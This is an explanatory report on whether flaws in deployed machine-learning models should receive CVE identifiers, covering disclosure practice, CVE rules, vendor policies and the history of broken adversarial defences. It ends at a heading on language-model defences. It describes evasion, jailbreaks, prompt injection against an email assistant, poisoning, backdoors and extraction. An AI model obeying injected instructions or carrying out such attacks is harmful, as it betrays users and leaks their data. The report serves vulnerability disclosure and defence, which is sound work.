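# Public vulnerability identifiers and disclosure for flaws in deployed machine-learning models

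## How software flaws get public identifiers, and where machine-learning models differ

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) ID is a public identifier for one disclosed security flaw in software or hardware. For example, CVE-2025-31700 identifies a flaw in a range of security cameras. The CVE catalogue dates from 1999. Software makers, security scanners, governments and customers use the same ID for a given flaw, and much of the world's patching is based on these IDs. Most flaws in the catalogue are mistakes in particular products, which the maker can usually correct. Machine-learning models have weaknesses of a different kind, and it is still an open question whether these should get CVE IDs.

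Suppose a shop buys a camera system with software that detects people, and the software fails to detect someone wearing a shirt with a certain printed pattern. The pattern exploits how the detector learned to recognise people, so it may well work in every other shop that uses the same detector. Should that flaw have a public identifier, so that a scanner on the shop's network could look it up and warn the owner?

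In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2020), Spring, Galyardt and colleagues used a thought experiment to examine what would follow, from discovery through to response, if flaws in training algorithms or in particular trained models received CVE IDs. One of their main examples was a printed T-shirt. They worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, whose CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) itself assigns CVE IDs. They made no strong recommendation for or against assigning IDs to these flaws.

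### One ordinary flaw, from report to patch

Cameras also have ordinary software flaws. In March 2025 researchers at the security company Bitdefender told the camera maker Dahua that anyone who could reach one of its Hero C1 cameras over the network could take it over without logging in. Security Affairs' *Dahua Camera flaws allow remote hacking. Update firmware now* describes these cameras as common in shops, warehouses and private homes. The cause was a buffer overflow. The camera's software copied part of an incoming request into a fixed-size block of memory without properly checking its length, so an over-long request overwrote adjacent memory, and a carefully built one let the sender run commands.

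CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. A security policy is the set of rules about what a system must not allow. Some of these rules are implicit because nobody needs to write them down, such as the rule that strangers may not run commands on a shop's camera.

In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw tells the supplier first, and the public only after a fix or an agreed delay. Bitdefender's *Vulnerabilities Identified in Dahua Hero C1 Smart Cameras* (2025) describes one case. Bitdefender sent its findings to Dahua on 28 March. Dahua confirmed them on 1 April, asked for more time on 23 April, and released patches on 7 July. Dahua published an advisory on 23 July, and Bitdefender published the technical details on 30 July.

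The flaw already had a CVE ID when the advisory appeared. These IDs come from the CVE Program, which the non-profit MITRE Corporation runs under contract to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The catalogue nearly lost its government funding in 2025 but got a last-minute reprieve (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*). MITRE leaves most of the numbering to CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations that may assign CVE IDs within a stated scope. There were about 120 CNAs in 2020 and, according to Rijo (2026) in *CVE*, more than 530 in August 2026, most of them software makers numbering the flaws in their own products. The others include bug bounty platforms, which pay people for reporting flaws, and national emergency response teams.

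Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the CNA whose scope best fits the flaw gets the first chance to assign a number. That CNA is often the supplier. If the supplier is not a CNA, MITRE, acting as the CNA of last resort, prefers that the supplier request the number, but it will accept a request from the finder if the supplier refuses or cannot be reached. A CNA often reserves a number weeks before disclosure so that the first advisory can include it. The year in the number is the year of reservation or disclosure and does not indicate how old the bug is.

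Once a CNA discloses the CVE ID, it has 72 hours to publish the CVE record, the catalogue's entry for the flaw. A record needs a prose description, at least one affected or possibly affected product, the type or cause of the flaw, and a link to a public source other than the record itself. Dahua's *Security Advisory* (2025) contains this kind of information. It gives the CVE ID, the type of flaw (buffer overflow), and a list of camera series, and it states that firmware built before 16 April 2025 is vulnerable and firmware built after that date is not.

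The new record then reaches the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the standards agency NIST, typically within an hour. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, the agency's analysts can add a category from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of types of flaw. If the record has no severity score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), they can add one from 0 to 10; Dahua had already scored its flaw at 8.1. They can also add the information scanners rely on most, which is the names and versions of the affected products in a standard form that a machine can match.

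Not every record gets this treatment any more. Since April 2026 NIST (2026) has listed every CVE ID but has given priority to flaws that attackers are known to exploit, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in software it classes as critical. The rest wait, because submissions have outgrown the staff. (Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, put the year's total past that mark by mid-November.)

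Many scanners identify what software is running and look it up in a table, without testing for the flaw itself. Spring and colleagues give the example of a web server running Apache version 2.2.31. If a scanner can identify that version, a lookup shows that it has CVE-2017-9788 and that the owner should install a newer one. For the shop's camera, the scanner checks whether the model is on Dahua's list and whether Dahua built its firmware before 16 April 2025. If both are true, the owner downloads the new firmware or waits for Dahua to push it through its cloud service. The next scan finds a later build date and no longer shows the warning.

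### What the number does and what it leaves undone

Rijo calls a CVE identifier "a name, not an assessment", which fits the system's history. Before 1999, each vendor and database used its own labels, so one flaw could have a dozen names. Two MITRE employees, David Mann and Steven Christey, proposed a common naming scheme in January 1999, and the list opened that September with 321 entries. The aim was for people with different tools and employers to be sure they were discussing the same bug.

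A CVE ID does not indicate how severe a flaw is. The severity score comes from a separate formula maintained by FIRST, an association of incident response teams. Neither MITRE nor the CNAs help with patching, and CNAs should assign an ID whether or not a fix exists. An ID also does not prove that a given owner is at risk, since a vulnerable camera may sit on an isolated network that no outsider can reach. It is not conclusive proof of a flaw either, because a supplier can contest a record, which then carries a "disputed" tag, and CNAs withdraw records that turn out to be duplicates or not vulnerabilities. Rijo cites a count of 1,787 such rejections in 2025, or 3.58 per cent.

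The absence of a number proves little too. Plenty of real vulnerabilities never get one, carelessly set file permissions being a common case.

Many security processes depend on the CVE ID, although its formal role is modest. The NVD accepts only flaws that have one. Spring and colleagues observe that when US government regulations tell agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, readers usually take "known" to mean "in the NVD". Under that reading, agencies don't have to patch a flaw that has no CVE ID. They conclude that CVE IDs drive the work of security teams more than vulnerabilities do. Federal rules have since become more selective. A directive that CISA issued in June 2026 has civilian agencies rank their patches by evidence of real attacks, how exposed the system is, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and the exploit's impact. But the catalogue of exploited flaws behind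 that ranking is a list of CVE IDs. A flaw still needs a CVE ID to enter most of these processes, so it matters whether the shirt gets one.

### From the single camera to the type of mistake

Security staff use the word "vulnerability" at several levels of breadth. The narrowest is an instance, such as one camera above a shop's till running old firmware. A scan of the shop's network produces a list of instances. The next level is the flaw in the product, which every instance shares and which a CVE ID identifies. The product can be a large family. TechRadar's *Hackers could take over millions of Dahua CCTV cameras* reports that Dahua confirmed 126 affected models, which share the number CVE-2025-31700. A still broader level is the type of mistake, which CWE catalogs. Buffer overflow is one such type, and any number of CVE IDs can be examples of it. Bitdefender reported two overflows to Dahua,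 in different parts of the same firmware, and they have separate CVE IDs.

The printed shirt fits on the same ladder, with a gap in the middle.

| | Camera takeover | Printed shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | One camera in the shop, with firmware from before 16 April 2025 | The detector running on this shop's video |
| Flaw in a product (CVE) | CVE-2025-31700 | No CVE ID; Spring and colleagues nickname the candidate "CVE-tee" |
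| Type of flaw (CWE) | Buffer overflow | CWE-1039, poor handling of adversarial changes to the input of a recognition system |

Flaws also differ in how deep in the design they lie, and Spring and colleagues distinguish four levels. At the configuration level, the software is sound but somebody has set it up badly, for example by letting every user of a Linux machine overwrite its system programs. At the implementation level, the code of a particular product contains a mistake. The camera overflow belongs here, as do most flaws with CVE IDs.

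The next level is protocols, the agreed rules by which devices communicate. If the rules are unsafe, every product that follows them inherits the problem. CVE-2014-3566 identifies such a flaw in TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. The top level is algorithms, which until now has mostly meant cryptography. CVE-2004-2761 identifies a weakness in MD5, a method of computing a short fingerprint of a file. Attackers can construct two different files with the same fingerprint. Careful programming can't fix this, so the remedy is to stop using MD5. Flaws at this level have been rare. Spring and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the last one the system had to deal with was probably the practical attack on MD5 in 2008.

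The higher the level, the more products one flaw reaches and the less any single supplier can do about it.

### What a deployed model consists of

"The model" in everyday speech covers at least three things, and a flaw can sit in any of them.

The training algorithm is the mathematical procedure that turns data into a working model. For neural networks this is usually some form of gradient descent, which adjusts the network's numerical weights a little at a time to reduce its errors on the training examples. The model object is the file produced by one particular training run, with its weights fixed. It has a version, people can copy it, and it can stay in use for years. Xu and colleagues designed the shirt pattern in Spring and colleagues' example against two object detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLO v2. Anyone could download trained versions of both, and a YOLO v2 file had been available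 since 2016. The application around the model object consists of the camera that supplies the picture, the code that prepares it, any monitoring, and the code that decides what to do when the detector reports a person or fails to.

Machine-learning systems also have ordinary software flaws, which the CVE Program handles without difficulty. For example, CVE-2018-10055 is a memory error in TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, and it resulted from a coding mistake that programmers could correct. Cases are harder when the code does exactly what its programmers intended but an attacker can still make the model misbehave.

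The shirt is an evasion attack, meaning that the attacker changes only the model's input. An adversarial example is an input crafted to produce a wrong or forbidden output. Much of the research on adversarial examples studies very small changes to an image, since these are easier to analyse mathematically. Spring and colleagues point out that real attackers have little reason to keep their changes small, and the bold print on the shirt is a large change.

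Language models, the kind behind chatbots, have brought two further attacks. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model produces something its developer trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, the user may be the victim. An attacker plants text in a web page, email or document, and when the model reads it on the user's behalf, it treats the text as instructions, even though the attacker has no authority to give any. If the application allows the model to send messages or run programs, the attacker can make the model do so.

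Poisoning happens earlier, during training, when an attacker who can add material to the training data changes what the model learns. The same kind of access can let an attacker plant a backdoor, which is more targeted. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input, such as a particular sticker on a road sign, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. An attacker can also put a backdoor into a finished model and offer the model for download.

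In an extraction attack, an attacker sends a model many queries and studies the answers. The attacker may then learn whether a certain person's record was in the training data, reconstruct parts of that data, or build a copy of the model.

How hard these attacks are depends partly on the attacker's access to the model. With full access, the attacker can load the model on a private machine, inspect its weights and experiment with it. With query access, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, as with a chatbot that runs on its maker's servers. (Older papers call these "white box" and "black box" access.) Full access makes attacks easier, but query access is often enough. Spring and colleagues cite a survey by Biggio and Roli which found that attackers who get feedback from a system can succeed without substantial knowledge of its algorithm or training data. Query access can also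 sometimes lead to full access. In special cases, researchers have used a model's outputs from well-chosen queries to rebuild it exactly, to the limit of the computer's numerical precision.

If the shop's supplier built the system on a public detector, anyone who guesses which one can download the same file and design a shirt at home to evade it before entering the shop.

### The shirt on the same route

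Put the shirt through the steps that the camera flaw went through, and it gets stuck in several places.

The differences begin with reporting the flaw. Bitdefender knew whom to contact, but researchers who attack models have tended to publish without telling anyone first. With a public detector, it is not obvious whom to tell, because no list exists of the products that contain it.

The next step is to assign an identifier, which requires deciding what the flaw is in. A model has a version and a file, like a software product, but the weakness is not limited to that file. CERT/CC's note VU#425163, which has no CVE ID, describes classifiers trained by gradient descent as vulnerable to arbitrary misclassification. That would make the flaw one in the algorithm, as with MD5, except that MD5 has a published internet standard and a body responsible for it, while nobody is responsible for gradient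 descent.

Even if a CNA assigned a CVE number to the model object, the scanner could use it only if it could detect that object in the shop's system. Web servers often report their version to anyone who connects, but sellers of proprietary products rarely reveal which model or algorithm is inside, and most organisations do not list models among their assets. Security teams already struggle to find out which ordinary code libraries their products contain. Spring and colleagues thought that simple scans for model flaws were unlikely and that, at least for some years, people would have to do the matching largely by hand. They also described the possibility that the numbers would exist but change nothing in practice because nobody would match them to systems in use.

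The last step was the patch, firmware with a later build date that Dahua's customers could install. In the thought experiment, the shop has no corrected detector to install, so it can only use mitigations, which make the flaw harder to exploit or less harmful but leave it in place. Spring and colleagues suggest a dress code, which is unlikely to suit a shop's customers, or infrared cameras with a detector trained on infrared images. The infrared system would be harder to fool because a pattern that works in body heat is much harder to make than a printed shirt.

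## What counts as a vulnerability in a model

A CNA that received a report about the printed shirt would first have to decide whether the report describes a vulnerability. The rules for that decision have become more detailed since Spring and colleagues wrote their thought experiment in 2020, but two careful people could still reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

### The two definitions

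CERT/CC defines a vulnerability very broadly, as whatever allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. Spring and colleagues note that the definition's list of possible causes includes design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems as well as software defects, so a vulnerability doesn't require a programming mistake. For example, building a security camera around a detector that a shirt can fool is a design decision, and if it lets someone violate a security policy, it is a vulnerability in CERT/CC's sense.

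The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules* (2020), which took effect that March, did not strictly define a vulnerability and mostly left the decision to each CNA's discretion. If a product's owner considered an issue to be a vulnerability, everyone else had to accept that. If a CNA found that an issue violated the product's security policy, it was supposed to treat the issue as a vulnerability. If a report showed only some negative impact, the CNA could decide either way.

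Version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's rules, in force since 25 August 2026, defines a vulnerability as one or more "weaknesses in a Product that can be exploited", with "a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". Such an impact means that secrets get out, somebody alters data or behaviour without permission, or the system stops working. After a semicolon, the definition adds CERT/CC's wording about violating a security policy. The rules don't make clear whether a flaw has to fit both descriptions or only one. This makes no difference for the overflow in Dahua's camera, which fits both because it lets a stranger run commands on the camera, but it can determine whether a flaw in a chatbot counts as a vulnerability.

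Under the rules, an issue with no security impact also should not count as a vulnerability. CNAs should accept a supplier's decision that its product has a vulnerability (in 2020 they had to), but a supplier's denial carries less weight. When a flaw is already public and the supplier's CNA declines to assign an ID, a supervising organisation called a Root must make its own decision. CNAs may not refuse an ID solely because the technology is artificial intelligence or machine learning. A CNA that can't decide after a good-faith effort whether an issue is a vulnerability should assign an ID anyway, so that people can refer to the "Vulnerability-like" issue while they argue about it.

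That last rule helps anyone who wants identifiers for model flaws, but it applies only when a CNA is really uncertain. A CNA that is confident a jailbreak is not a vulnerability has no reason to use it.

### Whose security policy?

With the camera takeover, Dahua, the shop and the shop's customers all have the same policy. Whether the shirt violates a policy depends on whose policy applies. The detector's developers reported how often it was right on a set of test photographs and made no claims about thieves. The company that sold the camera system may have advertised that it detects people. The shop's owner wants to see everybody who comes in. The shirt violates the shop's policy but probably not the developers'.

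Spring and colleagues suggest that the policy for a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, could be an accepted rate of false positives or false negatives. For a visitor detector, a false negative is a visitor it misses, and a false positive is an object, such as a coat stand, that it reports as a visitor.

Suppose the shop bought its system knowing that it misses 5 per cent of visitors, and 10,000 people come in over a month. The shop expects 500 misses. If one of the visitors wears the shirt and the detector is certain to miss him, the expected number of misses rises to 500.95, and the rate to 5.0095 per cent. The average miss rate barely changes, even though the one person with a reason to avoid detection has avoided it.

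An average error rate is the wrong guarantee when an attacker chooses the input. If a fingerprint reader accepts a wrong finger once in 50,000 tries, and someone makes a rubber finger that opens it every time, no buyer would accept that the rubber finger falls within the advertised error rate. Attacks that many people use at once do show up in the average. If every spammer adopts the same trick and a filter that used to miss 1 per cent of spam starts missing 30 per cent, the filter has plainly broken its policy.

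The shop could instead demand that the 5 per cent limit hold for each visitor separately, including visitors trying to avoid detection. The shirt would then clearly violate the policy. But some pattern would defeat almost any detector on sale, so few sellers would agree to such a policy, and a CNA could hardly treat it as implicit.

Chatbots raise a different problem, because their developers do publish rules, which may include a ban on using the chatbot to write malware. Most of these rules bind the user, whereas a security policy concerns what the system must not allow. A customer who asks a chatbot for a threatening letter and gets one on the first attempt has broken the usage rules without defeating any protection. A word processor's licence might also forbid writing such a letter, but nobody would report the breach as a vulnerability in the software.

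The case is stronger when the developer has also trained the model to refuse, because the refusal is a barrier that the developer wants to hold and may have publicised. The CVE Program lets a CNA judge whether an issue violates a security policy "or claim", so a public claim that the model won't help with malware should strengthen the case. But developers also train models to refuse requests for insults and crude jokes, and hardly anyone would call a crude joke a security failure. A workable distinction might be between refusals that protect a system, an account or somebody's data, and refusals that protect the outside world from what the model can tell people. That distinction puts most jailbreaks outside security, which will seem perverse to anyone who thinks help with a weapon is worse than a leaked invoice. But whether something is a security vulnerability doesn't depend on how much harm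 it does, and many CVE IDs belong to trivial flaws.

### Weaknesses, exploits and safety flaws

Arguments about models often confuse four terms that security staff distinguish. Suppose an email assistant can summarise a user's inbox and send messages. An attacker sends the user an email containing an instruction to forward the latest invoice to an outside address, and the assistant does so.

The weakness is the general type of mistake, in this case CWE-1427, the CWE Program's entry for failure to neutralise input that goes into a language model's prompt. The vulnerability is the occurrence of that weakness in this assistant. The exploit is the attacker's email. A safety flaw is a way the model can do harm whether or not anyone attacks it. If the assistant told the user to take double the dose of a medicine, that would be a safety flaw, even with no attacker and no broken security policy.

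In these terms, the shirt is an exploit, and so is the wording of a jailbreak. A website that lists 200 jailbreak prompts for one chatbot lists 200 exploits, which may have one vulnerability behind them, several, or none. Similarly, nobody gives a separate CVE ID to each over-long request that crashes the same camera.

Some people would rather have a process for the broader category than stretch the word "vulnerability" to cover it. AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* describes a process for "flaws" outside the classic definition. The process grew out of public exercises in attacking language models and reuses as much of the CVE process as possible.

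### Hard cases

The CVE rules that apply to the shirt have changed recently. Under version 4.0, which the CVE Program adopted in 2024, bypassing a detection system was not a vulnerability unless, for example, the product "explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern" and fails. A seller who advertised person detection had arguably made such a claim. Version 4.2.0 drops that example, and bypassing "inherently imperfect detection" now doesn't count unless, for example, the detection technique is "fundamentally ineffective" or its implementation has a specific vulnerability.

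That rule makes sense for antivirus scanners, which are expected to miss some viruses. The CVE Program doesn't state whether it also had neural networks in mind, but the wording fits a person detector fairly well. Someone who wanted a CVE ID for the shirt would now have to argue that the detector is fundamentally ineffective against people who try to evade it, even though it detects nearly everyone else. That is harder than showing that it doesn't work as advertised. A supplier could also cite the rule that physical attacks are generally not vulnerabilities, but the Program's examples are theft, damage and physical access to hardware, and the shirt's wearer never touches the camera. The shirt is therefore probably not a vulnerability under the current CVE rules, but it fits CERT/CC's definition if the shop's policy is the relevant one.

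A jailbreak that produces a harmless answer may still be evidence that the model's refusals don't hold in general. For example, a jailbreak might make a chatbot explain how to pick a simple lock, which any library book on locks also explains. The answer reveals no secret and leaves nobody worse off, so a CNA could decide under the rule about security impact that the jailbreak doesn't show a vulnerability. But security researchers routinely demonstrate serious flaws in harmless ways. Someone who finds a way to run any program on a stranger's computer will often prove it by opening the calculator, and the supplier doesn't dismiss the flaw because the demonstration was harmless. Whether the failure of a model's refusals matters depends on whether they were part of a security policy.

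If the same jailbreak produces working instructions for a dangerous pathogen, the potential harm is enormous, but the classification hardly changes. The instructions were not the developer's confidential data, and the developer's computers work as before. The harm falls on people who have nothing to do with the product. A CNA that relies on confidentiality, integrity and availability will probably decline to assign an ID, while one that relies on the security policy could assign one. Under the CVE rules, the potential for significant harm is a reason to assign an ID only after the CNA has decided that the flaw is a vulnerability. A CNA could also justify declining by describing the model's refusals as an inherently imperfect "exploit mitigation" and applying the same rule that counts against the shirt.

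The jailbreak would look much more like an ordinary security problem if the developer gave full answers about pathogens only to laboratories whose identity it had checked. A jailbreak that got those answers for an unchecked user would then defeat an access control, and "an increase in access for an attacker" is one of the Program's examples of a security impact.

Prompt injection that leaks a private file is the easiest case to classify. It is a vulnerability under either definition, because an attacker gets a confidential file that the user never allowed anyone to send out. People still disagree about whether the vulnerability is in the model or in the application that gave the model access to the file.

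A memorised phone number is harder to classify because the same behaviour in the same model may or may not be a vulnerability, depending on where the number came from. Language models can repeat pieces of their training data, so the right opening words might make one print a private person's number. That is a loss of confidentiality for someone who is neither the developer nor a user. If the number came from that person's own public web page, the leak matters little. If it came from medical records that a hospital used to train the model, the hospital has broken its duty to the patient, and the flaw resembles a password that a programmer left inside a program for anyone to extract, which security teams treat as a vulnerability. An outside researcher often can't find out where the number came from.

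An ordinary hallucination, such as an invented court case or date, is a defect, and sometimes a dangerous one, but it is not a vulnerability because it involves no attacker and breaks no security policy. An attacker could still exploit a predictable hallucination. If a coding assistant regularly recommended a software package that doesn't exist, someone could publish malicious code under that name and wait for programmers to install it. Erick Galinkin led a discussion of a related question, whether models that write insecure code should get CVE IDs, at an event covered in the CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Session Summaries 2024* (2024). The programs that contain the insecure code are clearly eligible for IDs, so an ID for the model would be in addition to theirs.

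A planted backdoor involves an attacker, a hidden trigger and a product that no longer does what its supplier intended. Under the CVE Program's rules, CNAs may treat a product that someone has modified to become malicious as a vulnerability, but they must not treat general-purpose malicious code as one. A popular detector that someone re-uploads with a backdoor can therefore qualify, while a model that its maker built as an attack tool from the start counts as malware.

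### NVIDIA's case against numbers for models

The chip and software company NVIDIA would handle most of these cases outside the model. According to NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, most proposals for a model CVE describe flaws in the software that loads or serves the model, supply-chain problems such as tampered files, or statistical behaviours common to all models. NVIDIA would have application designers deal with the statistical behaviours.

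NVIDIA's argument starts by interpreting CVE policy to require a weakness that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. This leaves out the wording about security policy, which gives a jailbreak or an adversarial shirt its best chance of counting as a vulnerability. A CNA could defend this interpretation, but it decides much of the question before the argument turns to models.

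NVIDIA then proposes a test of two questions. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether the problem is specific enough to this model that a CVE ID would help users find and remedy it, rather than just being another notice that all models are open to such attacks. NVIDIA nearly always answers no to both.

The reason for the first "no" is that a model under attack is still doing inference as designed. NVIDIA says that, given adversarial inputs, the model "applies its parameters as trained". But every model always does this, and ordinary software also runs as written. When someone exploits the overflow in the Dahua camera, the processor carries out its instructions exactly as programmers wrote them. People still consider the camera flawed because they compare what the code did with what the product was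 for.

The detector's "intended function" could therefore mean multiplying its inputs by its weights, in which case it can never fail, or detecting people, in which case it fails whenever someone walks past in the shirt. NVIDIA's conclusion depends on the first meaning, but buyers of detectors have the second in mind.

The lack of a fix is no reason to withhold an ID from the detector's flaw. The flaw does differ from a buffer overflow, where the code doesn't do what the programmer meant and someone can find the line and correct it. Nobody wrote the detector's weights, and no particular weight is wrong, but this difference concerns how hard the flaw is to repair. MD5 is also an awkward precedent for NVIDIA. Programs that used MD5 computed exactly the fingerprints they were supposed to, with no wrong line of code, yet the weakness has a CVE ID. The CVE Program cites it as an example of how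 a change over time, in this case faster computers, can turn an accepted design into a vulnerability.

The question about usefulness is the stronger part of the test. A shop can't act on a record that its detector, like all detectors, is open to adversarial patterns, and CWE already exists for general types of flaw. But NVIDIA wants the problem to be unique to one model, which the CVE rules don't require. CVE-2014-3566, for example, identifies a design flaw in SSL 3.0, the predecessor of TLS, and many different products that still supported SSL 3.0 shared it. An ID is useful to an owner if it separates affected products from unaffected ones. If a certain pattern hides people from YOLO v2 but not from a newer detector, a shop running YOLO v2 has learned something and can switch. If the same pattern or a slightly different one works on the newer detector, the shop has learned very little. Finding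 out which is true requires testing the detectors, however "vulnerability" is defined.

NVIDIA compares attacks on models with SQL injection to show where the blame should go. SQL is the language applications use to send commands to a database. If a web page asks for a customer's name and pastes whatever the visitor types into a command, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can change the command's meaning. In the "blind" form, the attacker never sees the data directly but reconstructs it from the answers to a long series of yes-or-no questions. The database works correctly throughout, and the flaw is in the application that passed the visitor's text along. In NVIDIA's view, attacks on models likewise result from an application's failure to control access or notice malicious queries.

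This argument is quite convincing for the email assistant. Its design let one program read messages from strangers, see private invoices and send mail. A more careful design would have required the user's approval before the program sent anything, and that change belongs in the application.

However, the comparison is imperfect because language models lack a safeguard that databases have. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Cisco observes that AI systems generally don't separate the control plane from the data plane, so instructions and the material to work on travel together. A developer can write "ignore any instructions in the following email" above the email, but the model may follow the email's instructions anyway. If a database had no safe way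 to handle a customer's name, most people would consider that a flaw in the database.

The CVE Program's counting rules contain a principle for roughly this situation. When a product is vulnerable because it uses another product's functionality, the flaw belongs to the shared functionality only if there is no secure way to use it. Otherwise, the flaw belongs to each application that failed to use it securely. The email assistant could use its model securely, though less conveniently, by not letting a model that reads strangers' mail send anything unsupervised. So NVIDIA's conclusion can hold despite the weakness in its analogy.

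It works less well for the shirt. The application can't restrict access to the model, because anyone who walks through the door supplies an input. It can't easily filter malicious inputs either, since that would take a second detector to recognise suspicious shirts, and an attacker can try to fool that one too. One could still blame the application for relying on a single camera and a single model, but the detector's output is most of what the shop paid for, so "application flaw" would then mean little more than having bought the product.

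NVIDIA's treatment of malicious model files is sound. Some file formats, such as Python's pickle, let a file contain code that runs when a program opens it. An attacker who hides code in a model file can take over the computer that loads it. The attack doesn't involve the weights, and converting the model to a safer format removes the danger, so any CVE ID belongs to the software that loads the file.

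NVIDIA allows one exception. If an attacker has poisoned the training data so that the model has a reproducible backdoor, the poisoned weights are "a discrete, trackable artifact" and may deserve a CVE ID, although NVIDIA thinks checks on where data and models come from will often serve better. The exception is reasonable, but it contradicts the rest of the argument. A backdoored model also applies its parameters as trained when it responds to the trigger with the attacker's answer, so correct inference can't be the reason to deny CVE IDs for flaws in clean models.

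Being a discrete, trackable file doesn't set the poisoned model apart either, since the clean YOLO v2 file is one too. The poisoned model differs in that somebody tampered with it and its users can fix the problem by deleting the file and getting a clean copy. Those are good reasons to assign a CVE ID. They suggest that NVIDIA's real criterion is whether a record would lead to a remedy. That is a practical objection to assigning IDs to most model flaws, and a stronger one than the claim that models can't have vulnerabilities.

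### What the CVE Program and the AI companies have decided

The CVE Program has been trying to decide what counts as an AI vulnerability since at least 2023. In July of that year, its governing board wanted guidance for CNAs on the scope of AI vulnerabilities, and the board's notes give "a model training issue" as an example of something that doesn't qualify (CVE Board, 2023).

In spring 2024, Board members and others spent most of a day sorting examples of AI "vulnerabilities" under the draft of what became version 4.0. They found no reason why CNAs could not assign CVE IDs to vulnerabilities in large language models, as the CVE Board (2024) recorded in April. This conclusion assumes that the flaw in question is a vulnerability, so it doesn't establish which flaws qualify, but it does rule out the view that models cannot have vulnerabilities.

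The Program published a blog post on AI-related vulnerabilities that year, the first in a planned series on what was in and out of scope. In August the CVE Board (2024) learned that the second post was not ready. The working group on AI had no trouble with ordinary flaws in AI tools, but it struggled with whether poor output is a vulnerability, whether it matters that an organisation got bad answers about business from a model trained on medical conditions, and how a record can name the affected version of a service that changes every day. By December one member was warning the CVE Board (2024) that outside organisations might define the scope if the Program didn't, and the working group had prepared a survey on what in AI is "CVE-able". In January the CVE Board (2025) heard that a document on the Program's stance was being prepared.

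On 1 October, the working group brought the CVE Board (2025) a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. The draft concentrated on prompt injection and on flaws in how software loads model files. The group emphasised that most issues arise in the applications of models and not in the models themselves. This is close to NVIDIA's view, with the important difference that it allows for some issues in the models themselves. Attendees discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and the need for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits.

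The playbook does not appear to have been published as of early December 2026. The revision history of version 4.2.0 lists no change specific to AI. The CVE Program (2026) held a large online forum on AI in July, but its subject was ordinary software flaws that AI finds. The Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* has the same subject. Some in the industry want the Program to go further. *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls for new AI vulnerability standards within frameworks such as the CVE Program, though it does not settle cases like the shirt.

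In the meantime, the suppliers that are CNAs write their own policies. OpenAI's policy, published on 20 November 2025, covers technical vulnerabilities that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, data or distributed software (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI treats jailbreaks, hallucinations and "policy bypasses" as AI safety matters outside the policy's scope, and asks people to report them through other channels. For flaws in scope, it will generally assign CVE IDs only to those in software it distributes, not to those on its own servers. It also excludes misconfigurations and anything it doesn't consider an important security issue.

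Excluding jailbreaks fits the reading of the definition based on confidentiality, integrity and availability. It probably doesn't break the rule against refusing IDs because of the technology involved, since OpenAI is excluding a kind of behaviour and would still assign an ID to an ordinary flaw in an AI product. Excluding server-side flaws may matter more in practice. Prompt injection that leaks a private file from a service on OpenAI's servers is a vulnerability by everybody's definition, but under this policy it would generally get no CVE ID. The reason may be that customers can't patch OpenAI's servers, since OpenAI singles out flaws that "require user action to resolve" for IDs.

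According to the CVE Board, Microsoft started an initiative in June 2024 to issue CVE IDs even for cloud flaws that require no action from customers, and Google followed with a similar one. These initiatives cover cloud services in general, so a leak from a hosted AI assistant could get a CVE ID, but they don't settle whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability. The CVE Program plainly expects some records for hosted services, because it requires a special tag for products that exist only in that form.

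A Root can override a supplier's policy. If a researcher publishes a flaw that OpenAI has announced it won't number, a Root has to decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if it is, direct another CNA to assign an ID within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. That decision should be easy for the leaked file. For a jailbreak, the Root would have to choose between the two descriptions in the definition without a published playbook.

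## Why most defended models remain open to attack

The debate over CVE IDs for models rests on the claim that a trained model remains vulnerable to an attacker who knows how its makers have protected it. If so, a supplier who learns of an attack can respond to it but cannot offer anything like Dahua's firmware update. Spring and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody knew, even in principle, how to prevent attacks on learning algorithms, and that researchers had quickly shown that most advice on defending models was inadequate. The best models have since become much harder to attack, but the claim still holds for nearly every defence that researchers have seriously attacked.

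### The record with image classifiers

Researchers call an attack adaptive if the attacker designed it with knowledge of the defence. Security engineers have long assumed that they face such attackers, because designs leak and anyone can buy a commercial product and experiment on it. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even after the enemy learns how it works.

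Researchers who defended image classifiers kept underestimating adaptive attacks, which are built to defeat a particular defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven worked by making the model's gradients useless. A gradient describes how the model's answer changes as each pixel changes, and most attack programs follow it towards a wrong answer. These defences stopped the usual programs, but adversarial examples still existed. Using adaptive attacks, they defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

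Carlini and colleagues followed in 2019 with *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide that tells anyone proposing a defence to try seriously to break it first. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past thirteen more published defences. The inventors had tried to test these defences against adaptive attacks, but the attacks they used were too weak.

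### Twelve defences for language models

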